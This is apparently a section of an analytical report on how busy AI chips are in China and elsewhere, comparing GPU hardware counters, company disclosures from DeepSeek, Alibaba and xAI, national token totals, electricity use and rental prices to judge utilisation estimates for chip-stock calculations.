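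The available evidence suggests that work has grown faster than the supply of chips. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the Shanghai conference that demand was expanding three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global. Taken literally, with supply growing by 146% a year, demand would grow by 438%, and a utilisation rate of 25% would rise to 55%. If the analyst still used the old rate, the estimate of the stock would be 2.2 times too high. But Xie gave no measure of demand, and the work done must have grown more slowly than the demand he described, because requests that go unserved for lack of chips do not add to it.

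Other figures support the same conclusion, but more weakly. National rack occupancy rose from below 60% in 2024, according to TMTPost, to 71.4% in June 2026. The card-hour rate rose from about 33% to 37% between the first half of 2024 and 2025, although the two figures may not cover the same centres. Neither series measures how busy the large companies' chips were in 2026, when token use grew fastest.

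A rate from 2025 therefore probably makes a 2026 estimate of China's stock too high. If that rate was 25%, the estimate could be at most four times too high, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. The bias would also shrink if chips arrived faster than companies could install them, because utilisation would fall again. The western park's nearly empty new hall is a small example.

A figure can also be older than the article that reports it. Inspur's 30% appeared in a September 2026 article that gave no date for the institute's calculation. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian think tank, gives rates as low as 20 to 30% for some western centres, the same range as in the earlier Reuters story, which may be its source. Corvino's sources for his 20% may likewise have been thinking of the glut of 2024 and 2025.

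### A passing stage or a lasting problem

Observers disagree about whether idle local centres will fill up as demand grows. ChinaTalk summarised the optimistic case in early 2025. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies rushed to train their own large models and bought every chip they could find. Many of them gave up in 2024, and TMTPost reported, without giving a source, that only about 10% of officially approved models were still in active training. Use of finished models had not yet grown enough to absorb the spare chips. Cloud companies and telecoms operators therefore expected a temporary surplus followed by a shortage, and some technical experts predicted the surplus would last until mid-2025.

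The large companies ran short, as this account predicted, but the local centres did not fill up on schedule. The low rates in the Reuters story date from July 2025, and *Study Times* was still warning in November 2026 about centres that failed to attract business.

According to The Strategist, the problem is structural because provinces compete for investment whether or not they have users, their centres hold incompatible chips, and remote sites struggle to find skilled staff. Beijing has told data centres to keep utilisation at 60% or more and has barred new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50%. More than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023. But construction continues, and in July 2026 work began on a 5.1 billion yuan centre in Qingyang, a western hub city, with racks for 100,000 chips.

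The strongest argument against a permanent glut is that demand is shifting from training to serving, which can use smaller centres and weaker chips. CAICT expects serving to replace training as the source of more than 70% of demand for AI computing. The centre in Lichuan filled up after it installed models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company iFlytek. Growing demand may therefore help centres that lack customers or suitable software, but it will do less for those whose chips are too old to run current models at a competitive cost.

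The answer affects how an analyst should update a utilisation rate. Suppose rising demand pushes the large companies in the invented fleet from 60% to 80% utilisation. If the local centres stay at 20%, the national rate rises from 44% to 56%. If they reach 60%, the national rate rises to 72%, and the same amount of work implies a stock 22% smaller than it would at 56%. The national rate can also rise without any site becoming busier. If the large companies buy most of the new chips and their share of capacity grows from 60% to 75%, the national rate rises from 44% to 50% even though the two groups stay at 60% and 20%.

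The published averages cannot show which of these changes is under way, because none of them separates the large companies from the local centres or follows the same group of chips from one year to the next. Data from a government monitoring platform could in principle show this. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that the platform was on trial in August 2026 and already monitored over 60% of the country's computing power.

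## Measurements from inside GPU clusters

Companies and universities that run clusters of AI chips (GPUs) can read utilisation from the hardware. Few publish the readings, though DeepSeek and Alibaba have released figures on their serving systems. Published rates range from 5% to over 60%, largely because operators read different counters.

### What a GPU's counters record

Most monitoring screens show what engineers call the busy counter. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel was running on the GPU. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, such as a single matrix multiplication. The counter doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernels used.

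An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of circuitry that do the calculations. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that a kernel using only one SM can make the busy counter read 100% while the other 107 are idle. A finer counter, SM activity, averages over all the SMs and would read about 1% in this case. But it counts an SM as active even while the SM is waiting for data from memory. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, SM activity of at least 80% is necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use.

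In large training runs, GPUs regularly exchange results with one another, and the exchange is itself a kernel. A GPU that is waiting for the others can therefore look fully busy. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a deadlock in which the counter stayed at 100% although the cluster was producing nothing. Power draw was a better guide:

| State of the GPUs | Busy counter | Power per GPU |
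|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100% | 940–1,040 W |
| Exchanging results | 100% | About 640 W |
| Short of training data | 55–100% | About 575 W |
| Deadlocked | 100% on all but one | 190–195 W |
| Idle | 0% | About 135 W |

Even a single reading can give two very different percentages, depending on which maximum it is compared with. GPUs run threads in groups called warps, and an H100 can hold 64 warps on each SM. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) measured a kernel that kept 7.6 warps on each SM. That is 12% of the hardware limit, but 95% of the eight warps that the kernel could fit.

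Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures useful arithmetic, and engineers normally calculate it from the design of the model. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by Nvidia staff, estimate it from two hardware counters instead:

MFU ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are working. In one test, an H100 multiplying large matrices continuously averaged 1,352 MHz, below its maximum of 1,830 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit power and heat. At that speed its MFU could not exceed 74%, even with the circuits active in every cycle. This probably explains why SemiAnalysis reached only 70 to 75% of the H100's peak.

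### University clusters and Nvidia's own

Sheinberg and colleagues recorded the activity of 319 A100s at Princeton University ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024. Average SM activity across the cluster was 29%, and half of the jobs averaged below 5%. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. The cluster's scheduler gave each job whole GPUs, so other jobs couldn't use the capacity that a job left idle.

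Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs of six types at another academic cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. For another 15% they had a program loaded but did almost nothing, and for the remaining 24% they had no program loaded.

The 61% is not directly comparable with Princeton's 29%. Lei and colleagues class a GPU as active if any of its main activity counters reaches 5%, or if it is moving a lot of data, so a chip working at a tenth of its capacity would count as active. They also exclude time when no job had reserved the GPU. They warn that their cluster does not represent industry fleets, because universities run more short experiments and debugging sessions.

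Companies that specialise in AI also measure low utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters and found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks. They say engineers consider 35 to 50% healthy. MFU data existed for only about a fifth of the workloads. In a separate sample of 608 training jobs on H100s in August and September 2025, the average was 25.1%.

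Some of the waste had simple causes. In one case, engineers training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, which made the GPUs wait for slow checks between steps. Turning it off raised hardware-measured utilisation 2.5-fold, although an outsider would have seen 256 allocated chips both before and after.

High readings can also be wrong. A job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet, but the hardware counters gave 26%. The training software had assumed that parts of the model were larger than they were, and correcting this lowered the reported MFU to 18%. An analyst should therefore be cautious about comparing MFU figures from different companies, especially for new kinds of model.

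### xAI's 11%

In spring 2026 the news site The Information reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of about 11% on some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, citing a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 to 46% for Meta and Google.

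Wccftech interprets the figure as the equivalent of only about 60,000 GPUs in use. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but it does not mean that the other 89% of the chips were switched off. If the memo's figure covers the whole fleet, it is the product of two rates:

fleet MFU = share of time busy × MFU while busy

If the GPUs had an MFU of 40% while busy, they would have been busy 28% of the time. At 20%, as in Nvidia's review, they would have been busy 55% of the time. They could also have been busy all the time at an MFU of 11%. Pedersen and colleagues recorded nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs each that averaged 13.6% while running, and ten jobs on 1,536 GPUs that averaged 12.4%. If the memo covered only chips in training jobs, it can't be used to estimate how many others were idle.

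The Information attributes low utilisation partly to researchers pausing between training experiments to study the results. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre was poorly suited to training because it mixed types of GPU. In a synchronised training run, faster chips have to wait for slower ones, which lowers MFU without lowering the busy counter's reading.

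*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, a short web summary, reports that xAI staff reran finished tests to make their usage look higher. It credits The Information but quotes nobody and gives no details, so the claim remains unconfirmed. If it is true, the reruns would have raised MFU as well as the busy counter, because the chips did the arithmetic, and the share of xAI's computing that served a purpose would have been even lower than 11%.

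The memo is also a poor guide to how xAI's chips were used later. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs, mainly to serve its models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November Musk was warning engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had merged with xAI in February. Leaving a GPU idle now had an obvious cost, because a customer could have rented it.

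### Rented GPUs in the cloud

The lowest widely quoted measurement comes from Cast AI, an American software company. Its president, Laurent Gil, reported in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) that GPU utilisation averaged 5% across tens of thousands of clusters that customers were running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Kubernetes is a widely used system for distributing programs over many machines.

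The sample was likely to produce a low utilisation figure. Cast AI (2026) describes the clusters as "non-optimized", and the company sells software that optimises them. Companies that had already fixed low utilisation would not be in the sample. Most of the world's AI chips are in much larger fleets run by companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, whose engineers work full-time on keeping the chips in use.

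The result could also depend on how clusters are weighted. If each counts equally, a company with one little-used GPU affects the average as much as a company with hundreds. Gil mentions a cluster of 136 H200s that sustained 49% utilisation, and TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused* reports that the same organisation reached 30% on its H100s.

Still, many small customers plausibly keep their GPUs idle most of the time. They often give every model its own GPU, even if requests arrive only now and then. Gil also says that customers hoard GPUs they are not using because they may not get them back, which makes the shortage worse. All these chips are rented and earning the cloud provider money, so the provider could truthfully report an allocation rate near 100% for the same machines on which Cast AI measured 5% utilisation.

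### DeepSeek's serving system

DeepSeek published a rare account of a large serving system in operation, which 智东西 (2025) reported on 1 March. It covers 24 hours from noon on 27 February, when the company was serving its V3 and R1 models on nodes of eight H800s each. According to the copy of DeepSeek's note reproduced by Atlas Cloud, the service occupied 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at its peak, processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Another copy, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), has the same figures.

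The number of GPU-hours follows directly:

226.75 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 43,536 GPU-hours

DeepSeek also gave a daily cost of $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing the cost by the rent gives exactly 43,536 GPU-hours, so the figures are at least consistent with one another.

The number of tokens per GPU-hour depends on which tokens the analyst counts. DeepSeek had already processed the same text and stored the results for 342 billion of the input tokens, so the GPUs could skip most of the work on those tokens.

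| Tokens counted | Total for the day | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 776 billion | 17.8 million |
| Without stored input | 434 billion | 10.0 million |
| Output only | 168 billion | 3.9 million |

Corvino assumed 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. An H800 counts as one H100e, so DeepSeek's average was 22 times that figure counting all tokens, and nearly five times counting only output tokens. DeepSeek serves models unusually efficiently, and other Chinese companies may have had much lower throughput. Even so, Corvino's assumed throughput looks much too low for a service of this kind.

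The 226.75 nodes were assigned to serving, but DeepSeek did not disclose how hard they were working. A test of the same kind of system allows a rough estimate. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version running on nodes of eight H100s, with separate nodes for reading prompts and for generating answers. Under full load, a node could read 52,300 tokens per second or generate 22,300. At those speeds, DeepSeek's day would have required:

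- 59 nodes to read the 266 billion input tokens that were not stored
- 87 nodes to generate the 168 billion output tokens

That makes 146 nodes, or 64% of the average number in use. The rest of the capacity would have been slack.

The 64% estimate depends heavily on the test chosen. Developers of vLLM, another open-source serving project, cite a sustained 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in conditions close to production. If those are output tokens, a node would generate 17,600 a second, and DeepSeek's utilisation would be 75%. The H800 also has slower links to other chips than the H100, and DeepSeek's users may have sent longer conversations than the testers did. Both would mean the nodes were working harder than the estimate suggests.

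### Alibaba's rarely used models

DeepSeek was serving two very popular models, whereas Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio offers thousands, most of which get little use. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined traffic to 779 of the Model Studio models and found that 94.1% of them received only 1.35% of requests but took up 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. On average, each of these GPUs handled about a sixteenth as many requests as a GPU serving the popular models. The figures come from a single hour of traffic, according to their conference slides.

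A GPU that serves one rarely used model can look much busier than it is. In a typical case from the Aegaeon paper, a request arrives every 27 seconds on average (0.037 per second) and takes 16.79 seconds to answer. If requests arrive at random, the share of time with at least one in progress is:

1 − e^(−0.037 × 16.79) ≈ 46%

The busy counter would show roughly the percentage of time spent generating answers, since the GPU runs kernels almost continuously while it generates one. But if all its requests were for one popular model, the GPU could batch them and handle several per second. It is therefore doing only about 1% of the work it could do.

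Alibaba's Aegaeon system lets as many as seven models share a GPU. It switches between models partway through answers, so a request for one model doesn't have to wait for another to finish. In a trial deployment with 47 models, Alibaba cut the number of H20 GPUs from 1,192 to 213. GPU utilisation averaged 48.1% over 70 hours, compared with 13.3% under the lightest load and 33.9% under the heaviest before the change.

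These percentages measure how much of the time the GPUs were busy, not how much work they did. After the change, 213 GPUs were busy 48.1% of the time, equivalent to about 102 GPUs being busy constantly. Spread over the original 1,192 GPUs, the same busy time would give a rate of 8.6%, lower than the earlier rate for the most lightly loaded models. Unless demand had fallen, the pooled GPUs must have done more work in each busy second. An analyst who relied on the old rates would not have predicted that 82% of the GPUs were unnecessary.

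However, rarely used models are unlikely to explain a very low national utilisation rate. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all of the roughly 5,300 GPUs that served these models, it would free about 4,400, or 15% of the 30,000. The saving would also be smaller at companies that offer only a few models.

Memory readings can also mislead. *Harvest* (2026) reports that GPUs in one cloud provider's serving cluster had 43% of their memory in use on average, with a median of 29%. These figures don't show how busy the chips were, because a GPU can have a large model loaded and no requests to answer.

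### Why peaks limit the average

An operator that wants to answer every request promptly needs enough chips for the busiest moment. At all other times some of them have nothing to do, so:

average utilisation ≤ average load ÷ peak load

If the number of nodes is used to measure load, DeepSeek's ceiling is 226.75 ÷ 278, or 82%. The true ceiling was lower if traffic varied more than the number of nodes did. With the same pattern of demand, an operator that keeps 20% more chips than its peak requires, to cover breakdowns and sudden bursts of traffic, would have a ceiling of 68%. Xiang and colleagues say that Alibaba keeps spare GPUs for both reasons.

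Growth lowers the ceiling on utilisation further if a company buys chips well in advance. Suppose demand grows fivefold over a year at a steady rate, and on 1 January the company installs all the chips it will need by the end of December. Average demand over the year is about half of the December peak. Combined with DeepSeek's daily pattern, this gives a ceiling of 41%. If the company buys every quarter instead, the ceiling rises to 67%. A country whose companies stockpile chips because they fear export controls could therefore have low utilisation even with strong demand.

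Sharing chips between services can raise the maximum average utilisation. Two services that each need 60 chips on average and 100 at their peak would need 200 chips in separate fleets, and utilisation could not exceed 60%. If their peaks fell at different hours and their combined demand never exceeded 150 chips, a shared fleet of 150 could reach 80%. Chinese services probably gain less from sharing than global ones, because most of their users are awake and at work at the same hours.

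Operators can also change the pattern of demand. Alderson (2026) writes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic's busiest period came when the European and American working days overlapped, and that in 2026 the company began to count use in those hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. This encouraged subscribers to move work to quieter times. After leasing Colossus 1, Anthropic lifted its peak-hour restrictions for some subscribers, according to Tom's Hardware.

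The ceiling on utilisation disappears if an operator has other work for GPUs that serving doesn't need. DeepSeek moved nodes from serving to research and training at night. On average, serving used 51 fewer nodes (410 GPUs) than at its peak, freeing them for this work. If they had stood idle, the 64% estimate of DeepSeek's serving utilisation would have fallen to 53%, close to Corvino's assumption of 55%. Corvino counts serving and training chips separately, so he would count a GPU twice if it did both jobs.

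### Which rates fit an estimate of the chip stock

Few of the published measurements suit a demand-side estimate.

| Measurement | Rate | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, derived from its token totals | 64–75% | Serving utilisation at an efficient company |
| Alibaba, rarely used models after pooling | 48% | Serving utilisation for a pooled service |
| Alibaba, the same models before pooling | 13–34% | Serving utilisation for rarely used models only |
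| xAI and Nvidia, MFU | 11–25% | Neither serving nor whole-fleet utilisation |
| Princeton, SM activity | 29% | Neither |
| Lei and colleagues, active time in long jobs | 61% | Neither |
| Cast AI | 5% | Neither |

The MFU figures are still useful for converting a training run's operations into chip-hours, with 20 to 40% as a plausible range.

Corvino's 55% utilisation figure for serving is reasonable given the DeepSeek and Alibaba figures, though both of those come from skilled operators that chose to publish. Idle local centres would lower the national average.

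None of these measurements gives whole-fleet utilisation, because they cover only installed machines. An analyst has to estimate it by multiplying the share of chips that are installed by the share of time those chips are busy. If 60% to 90% of China's chips are installed, as the estimates of installed capacity suggest, and installed chips are busy 48% to 75% of the time, whole-fleet utilisation would be between 29% and 68%. That is well above Corvino's 20%, but it assumes that all Chinese operators keep their chips as busy as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, and that training clusters are as busy as serving clusters.

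DeepSeek's disclosure makes it possible to estimate the number of chips used for serving without assuming a utilisation rate. Its figure of 17.8 million tokens per GPU-hour is an average over every hour in which a GPU was assigned to serving, including idle time. Dividing a country's hourly token count by this figure gives the number of chips deployed for serving, so dividing again by a 55% utilisation rate would count the idle time twice. The analyst would still need to know how closely other companies' models, hardware and mix of tokens resemble DeepSeek's.

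## Inferring use from tokens, electricity and rental prices

Few outsiders can read a company's GPU counters, but the token totals that Chinese officials announce, the electricity use of China's data centres and the rental prices of AI chips are all public. To estimate utilisation from any of these, an analyst needs a second number that is harder to find, such as how many tokens a chip processes in an hour or how much power it draws while idle.

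### Token totals

Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, announced the official total of more than 140 trillion tokens a day on 24 March 2026 (People's Daily, 2026). The agency's figure for the end of 2025 was 100 trillion a day. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the agency's count for the whole year as about 21.1 quadrillion, which is an average of 58 trillion a day.

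In July 2026, Wang Guanhua of the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) said that daily token use had reached several hundred trillion, which could mean anything from about 200 trillion to 900 trillion. TechNode's June figure of 500 trillion is within that range.

The conversion to utilisation is a single division:

share of the stock serving tokens = tokens per hour ÷ (tokens per H100e-hour × chip stock)

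The March total comes to 5.8 trillion tokens an hour. Corvino assumed 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour in ChinaTalk, and at that rate processing those tokens would take 7.3 million H100e, as his reader calculated. That is nearly four times the industry ministry's capacity total for the same month, which is 1.9 million H100e if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. At the 17.8 million tokens per GPU-hour implied by DeepSeek's disclosure, it would take about 330,000, or 17% of the ministry's total.

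Throughput is therefore a second efficiency assumption, and it affects the estimate more than the utilisation rate does. Switching from Corvino's throughput to DeepSeek's changes the estimate 22-fold, whereas Corvino's range for whole-fleet utilisation changes it threefold. The estimate of 330,000 chips also includes some idle serving chips, because DeepSeek's throughput figure allows for them.

The rate derived from DeepSeek's note on Atlas Cloud also depends on which tokens the analyst counts. Liu did not split his total into new input, stored input and output, so the table shows what 140 trillion tokens a day would imply under each way of counting.

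| Tokens in the official total | DeepSeek's rate, tokens per GPU-hour | H100e deployed | Share of the ministry's 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 17.8 million | 0.33 million | 17% |
| All except stored input | 10.0 million | 0.59 million | 31% |
| Output only | 3.9 million | 1.5 million | 79% |

Cloud companies charge for input as well as output, so the official total probably includes both, and the last row is the least likely.

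### Why one company's throughput does not fit a country

The average GPU time per token depends on the mix of input and output tokens, even when the model and hardware stay the same. In LMSYS's test, each H100 could process 23.5 million input tokens an hour or generate 10 million output tokens, so an output token took 2.3 times as much GPU time as an input token. The next table applies these speeds to three mixes and assumes that stored input takes no GPU time. The first and last mixes are invented.

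| Mix | Tokens per busy GPU-hour | H100e busy at 140 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Equal input and output, nothing stored | 14 million | 0.41 million |
| DeepSeek's mix in February 2025 | 28 million | 0.21 million |
| An agent that reads 30 tokens for each one it writes, 90% of them stored | 136 million | 0.04 million |

The agent's figure is too optimistic. Stored text still takes GPU time, because the GPU has to fetch it from memory again for each new token, and LMSYS used inputs of only about 2,000 tokens. But the direction is right, and it matters for 2026 because TechNode attributes part of the growth in demand to agents that repeatedly retrieve information and reread their context. A shift towards agents could multiply the national token count while GPU time grew much more slowly.

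Model size has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that the average size of the models behind current demand is unknown, and that token totals don't reflect gains in efficiency. A model with 3.7 billion active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token of DeepSeek's V3. If four-fifths of China's tokens came from models that small and the rest from models like V3, the 330,000 figure would fall to about 90,000. Models larger than V3 would raise it.

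Chinese hardware would also raise the estimate. Goldman Sachs estimates that servers with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800, according to udn's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). On paper, a 910C is rated at 0.76 of an H100. If the servers hold equal numbers of chips, a fleet of 910Cs would need 2.3 to 4.6 times as many H100e as a fleet of H800s to produce the same number of tokens.

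### Doubts about the totals themselves

ByteDance's share of the total raises the question of who accounts for the rest. Its Doubao model handled 120 trillion tokens a day at the start of April 2026 and 180 trillion in June, according to TMTPOST's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). Subtracting these from the national figures leaves about 20 trillion a day for everyone else in March and 320 trillion in June, a sixteenfold rise in three months.

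Some companies did grow very fast. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model handled 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2. But the officials may also have added companies to their count between March and June, or ByteDance may define a token call differently. The officials could also count a call twice if a cloud platform and a company that resells its models both report it.

An analyst who ignored all this and kept DeepSeek's throughput fixed would find that chips deployed for serving tokens rose from 17% of official capacity in March to 53% in June. Utilisation probably rose that spring, but it is unlikely to have tripled in one quarter. Wider coverage and less compute per token more likely explain much of the increase. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that an official yearbook published in November still used the March figure,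 so an analyst who pairs it with autumn capacity would instead underestimate utilisation.

Token totals also leave out training, recommendation and much of surveillance. The token test can rule out a national average of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour if the official total is even roughly right, but it cannot distinguish a serving fleet of 100,000 H100e from one of a million.

### From electricity to utilisation

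Electricity has the advantage that it covers training, recommendation and every other workload. But an idle chip still draws power, so a data centre at half its maximum power is less than half utilised. If u is the share of time that the chips work, then:

average power = u × full-load power + (1 − u) × idle power

Dividing by full-load power and rearranging gives:

u = (load share − idle share) ÷ (1 − idle share)

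The load share is average power divided by full-load power, and the idle share is idle power divided by full-load power.

*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* measured about 1,000 W per GPU during computation and 135 W when idle, which is an idle share of 13.5%. If such GPUs averaged 500 W over a month, their load share would be 50% and their utilisation 42%:

(0.50 − 0.135) ÷ (1 − 0.135) = 0.42

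The formula assumes that a chip is either fully busy or idle. The B300s also spent time waiting for training data, drawing about 575 W, and the formula would give 51% utilisation for a cluster that stayed in that state. It gives about 7% for the deadlocked B300s, which the counter showed as fully busy.

The idle share is higher for a whole building than for a single GPU, because processors, network switches, fans and pumps keep running while the GPUs are idle. At a load share of 60%, raising the assumed idle share from 13.5% to 35% lowers the estimated utilisation from 54% to 38%.

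### China's 170 terawatt-hours

China's computing centres used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the country's National Energy Administration. That is an average of 19.4 gigawatts (GW) over the year's 8,760 hours. SemiAnalysis, cited by udn, counted more than 24 GW of delivered data-centre capacity in 2026. Dividing the average draw by this capacity gives a load share of 81%. Adjusting for the share of full power that a B300 draws when idle gives a utilisation of 78%.

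The result is far above the 37% that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found in its card-hour count, but it is meaningless because the two figures behind it are not comparable. The power figure is for 2025, while SemiAnalysis's capacity total is for 2026. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects capacity to grow by 25% during 2026 (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*). If SemiAnalysis's total refers to the end of 2026 and grew at the same rate, it would have been 19.2 GW a year earlier. That is less than the average power the centres drew in 2025, which is impossible if both figures cover the same buildings and equipment.

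The 24 GW and the electricity total probably do not cover the same data centres. SemiAnalysis tracked just over 1,000 facilities, while the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by July 2025. The 24 GW may also exclude cooling, which the electricity total presumably includes. The government's target for the end of 2025 was for data centres to draw, on average, less than 1.5 times the power used by their computing equipment. If the ratio had been exactly 1.5, the computing equipment would have averaged 12.9 GW, giving a load share of 54% and utilisation of 47%.

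Selvaraju and colleagues give different values for both quantities. They put capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025. They also forecast that consumption will grow by 19% a year for five years to reach 289 TWh in 2030, which implies about 121 TWh in 2025. The table combines the two electricity figures with the two capacity figures.

| Electricity used in 2025 | Load share at 24 GW | Load share at 32 GW |
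|---|---|---|
| 170 TWh (National Energy Administration) | 81% | 61% |
| About 121 TWh (Selvaraju and colleagues) | 58% | 43% |

With the B300's idle share, utilisation could be anything from 34% to 78%, depending only on whose figures the analyst picks.

Even a reliable national load share would be little help in estimating how heavily AI chips are used. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that AI and other high-performance computing make up 39% of China's data-centre capacity in 2026. Suppose AI centres make up 40% of capacity and the national load share is 60%. If ordinary data centres run at a load share of 50%, the AI centres must run at 75%, which corresponds to a utilisation rate of 71%. If ordinary data centres run at 70%, the AI centres must run at 45%, which corresponds to a utilisation rate of 36%.

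AI chips may account for a fairly small part of the electricity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) profiles a data centre in Inner Mongolia that probably uses Huawei 910Cs. It estimates that the site has 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 1.6 million H100e in the official total for the end of 2025 would draw 2.9 GW at full load, or 4.3 GW with a generous allowance for cooling. If their utilisation rose from 30% to 60%, national consumption would rise by about 10 TWh a year, which is much less than the 49 TWh difference between the two estimates of national consumption.

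Weaker chips such as the H20 probably use more power per H100e than the 910C, so the true effect could be larger. Even if it were twice as large, it would be less than half the difference between the two estimates.

Capacity figures also include empty space, so a half-empty building has a low load share even if every chip in it is busy. Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. The National Energy Administration reports that electricity use at the computing hub in Inner Mongolia grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, but this doesn't establish that chips became busier, because new buildings and fuller racks would also increase consumption.

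### Meters and thermal images at single sites

Many of these problems disappear at a single site where the analyst knows what the building contains. If a meter at Bayin Ulanqab showed that the computing equipment averaged 130 MW, or 59% of Epoch AI's estimate of 221 MW, utilisation would be 52% with an idle share of 13.5% and 41% with an idle share of 30%. This range is much narrower than that of any national calculation, although error in the 221 MW estimate would widen it.

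A moderate number of meters could cover much of the country's capacity. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei to have a combined 13.7 GW by the end of 2026, equal to 57% of the 24 GW it counted as delivered. ByteDance rents almost all of its space, so its landlords would have many of the readings. Each site would need a separate meter for its AI halls, since these companies run ordinary servers too. Grid companies and operators hold these readings, and outsiders could see them only if governments required operators to report their energy use.

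Outsiders can use satellite images instead. Epoch AI derives its power figures partly from images of a site and a model of its cooling equipment. This shows how much heat the site can remove, which is a measure of capacity, but not how much heat it is producing on a given day.

In principle, an analyst could estimate a site's electricity use from a thermal image. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system releases outdoors, so a busy site should be warmer than an idle one. But a thermal camera records surface temperatures, and converting those into megawatts requires the air temperature, the wind and the type of cooling. A site that cools by evaporating water sends much of its heat away as vapour, so its equipment may look cool even under a heavy load. The analyst would need to calibrate the method on a similar site with a known load, and the estimate would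 still have a wide margin of error before the idle-share formula was applied.

Timing can also bias the estimate, because many imaging satellites pass over a place at the same local time on each visit and would always capture the same part of the daily load cycle. If the nodes that DeepSeek did not need for serving at night had cooled down, an image taken at peak load would have overstated the average load by 23%.

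Thermal images are better suited to checking whether a building that should hold thousands of chips is running at all. A cold building would support Corvino's 20% figure, but the images could not show whether the chips were switched off or had never arrived. They also would not reveal chips stored in warehouses.

### Rents

Rental prices are the most up-to-date public signal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. These prices come from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and customers, which SemiAnalysis checks against actual deals. By March, GPUs of every type were sold out in the on-demand market, where customers rent without a long contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

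This is strong evidence that the allocation rate in the rental market was close to 100%, but it is almost no help in estimating how busy the rented chips were.

A shortage may lower the utilisation of rented chips, because it encourages the hoarding that Gil described. SemiAnalysis found that customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them up despite higher prices. At $2.35 an hour, keeping an idle H100 costs about $1,700 a month. Some customers divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Subletting puts spare chips to work, but it also means those customers had rented more than they needed.

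Rents can rise for reasons unrelated to how busy chips are. In early 2026 memory became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then postponed or abandoned new clusters, which made existing ones scarcer. The one-year contract also covers only part of the market. AI laboratories rent their largest clusters for four or five years, and companies such as Google own most of their chips, so neither group's utilisation directly affects the index.

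In the on-demand market, providers usually hold their advertised prices steady for long periods and change them only when they have too many or too few free GPUs. SemiAnalysis therefore regards the share of GPUs rented as a better short-term indicator of demand than price. It calls this share "utilisation", but the figure is an allocation rate and would be the wrong number to use in a demand-side estimate.

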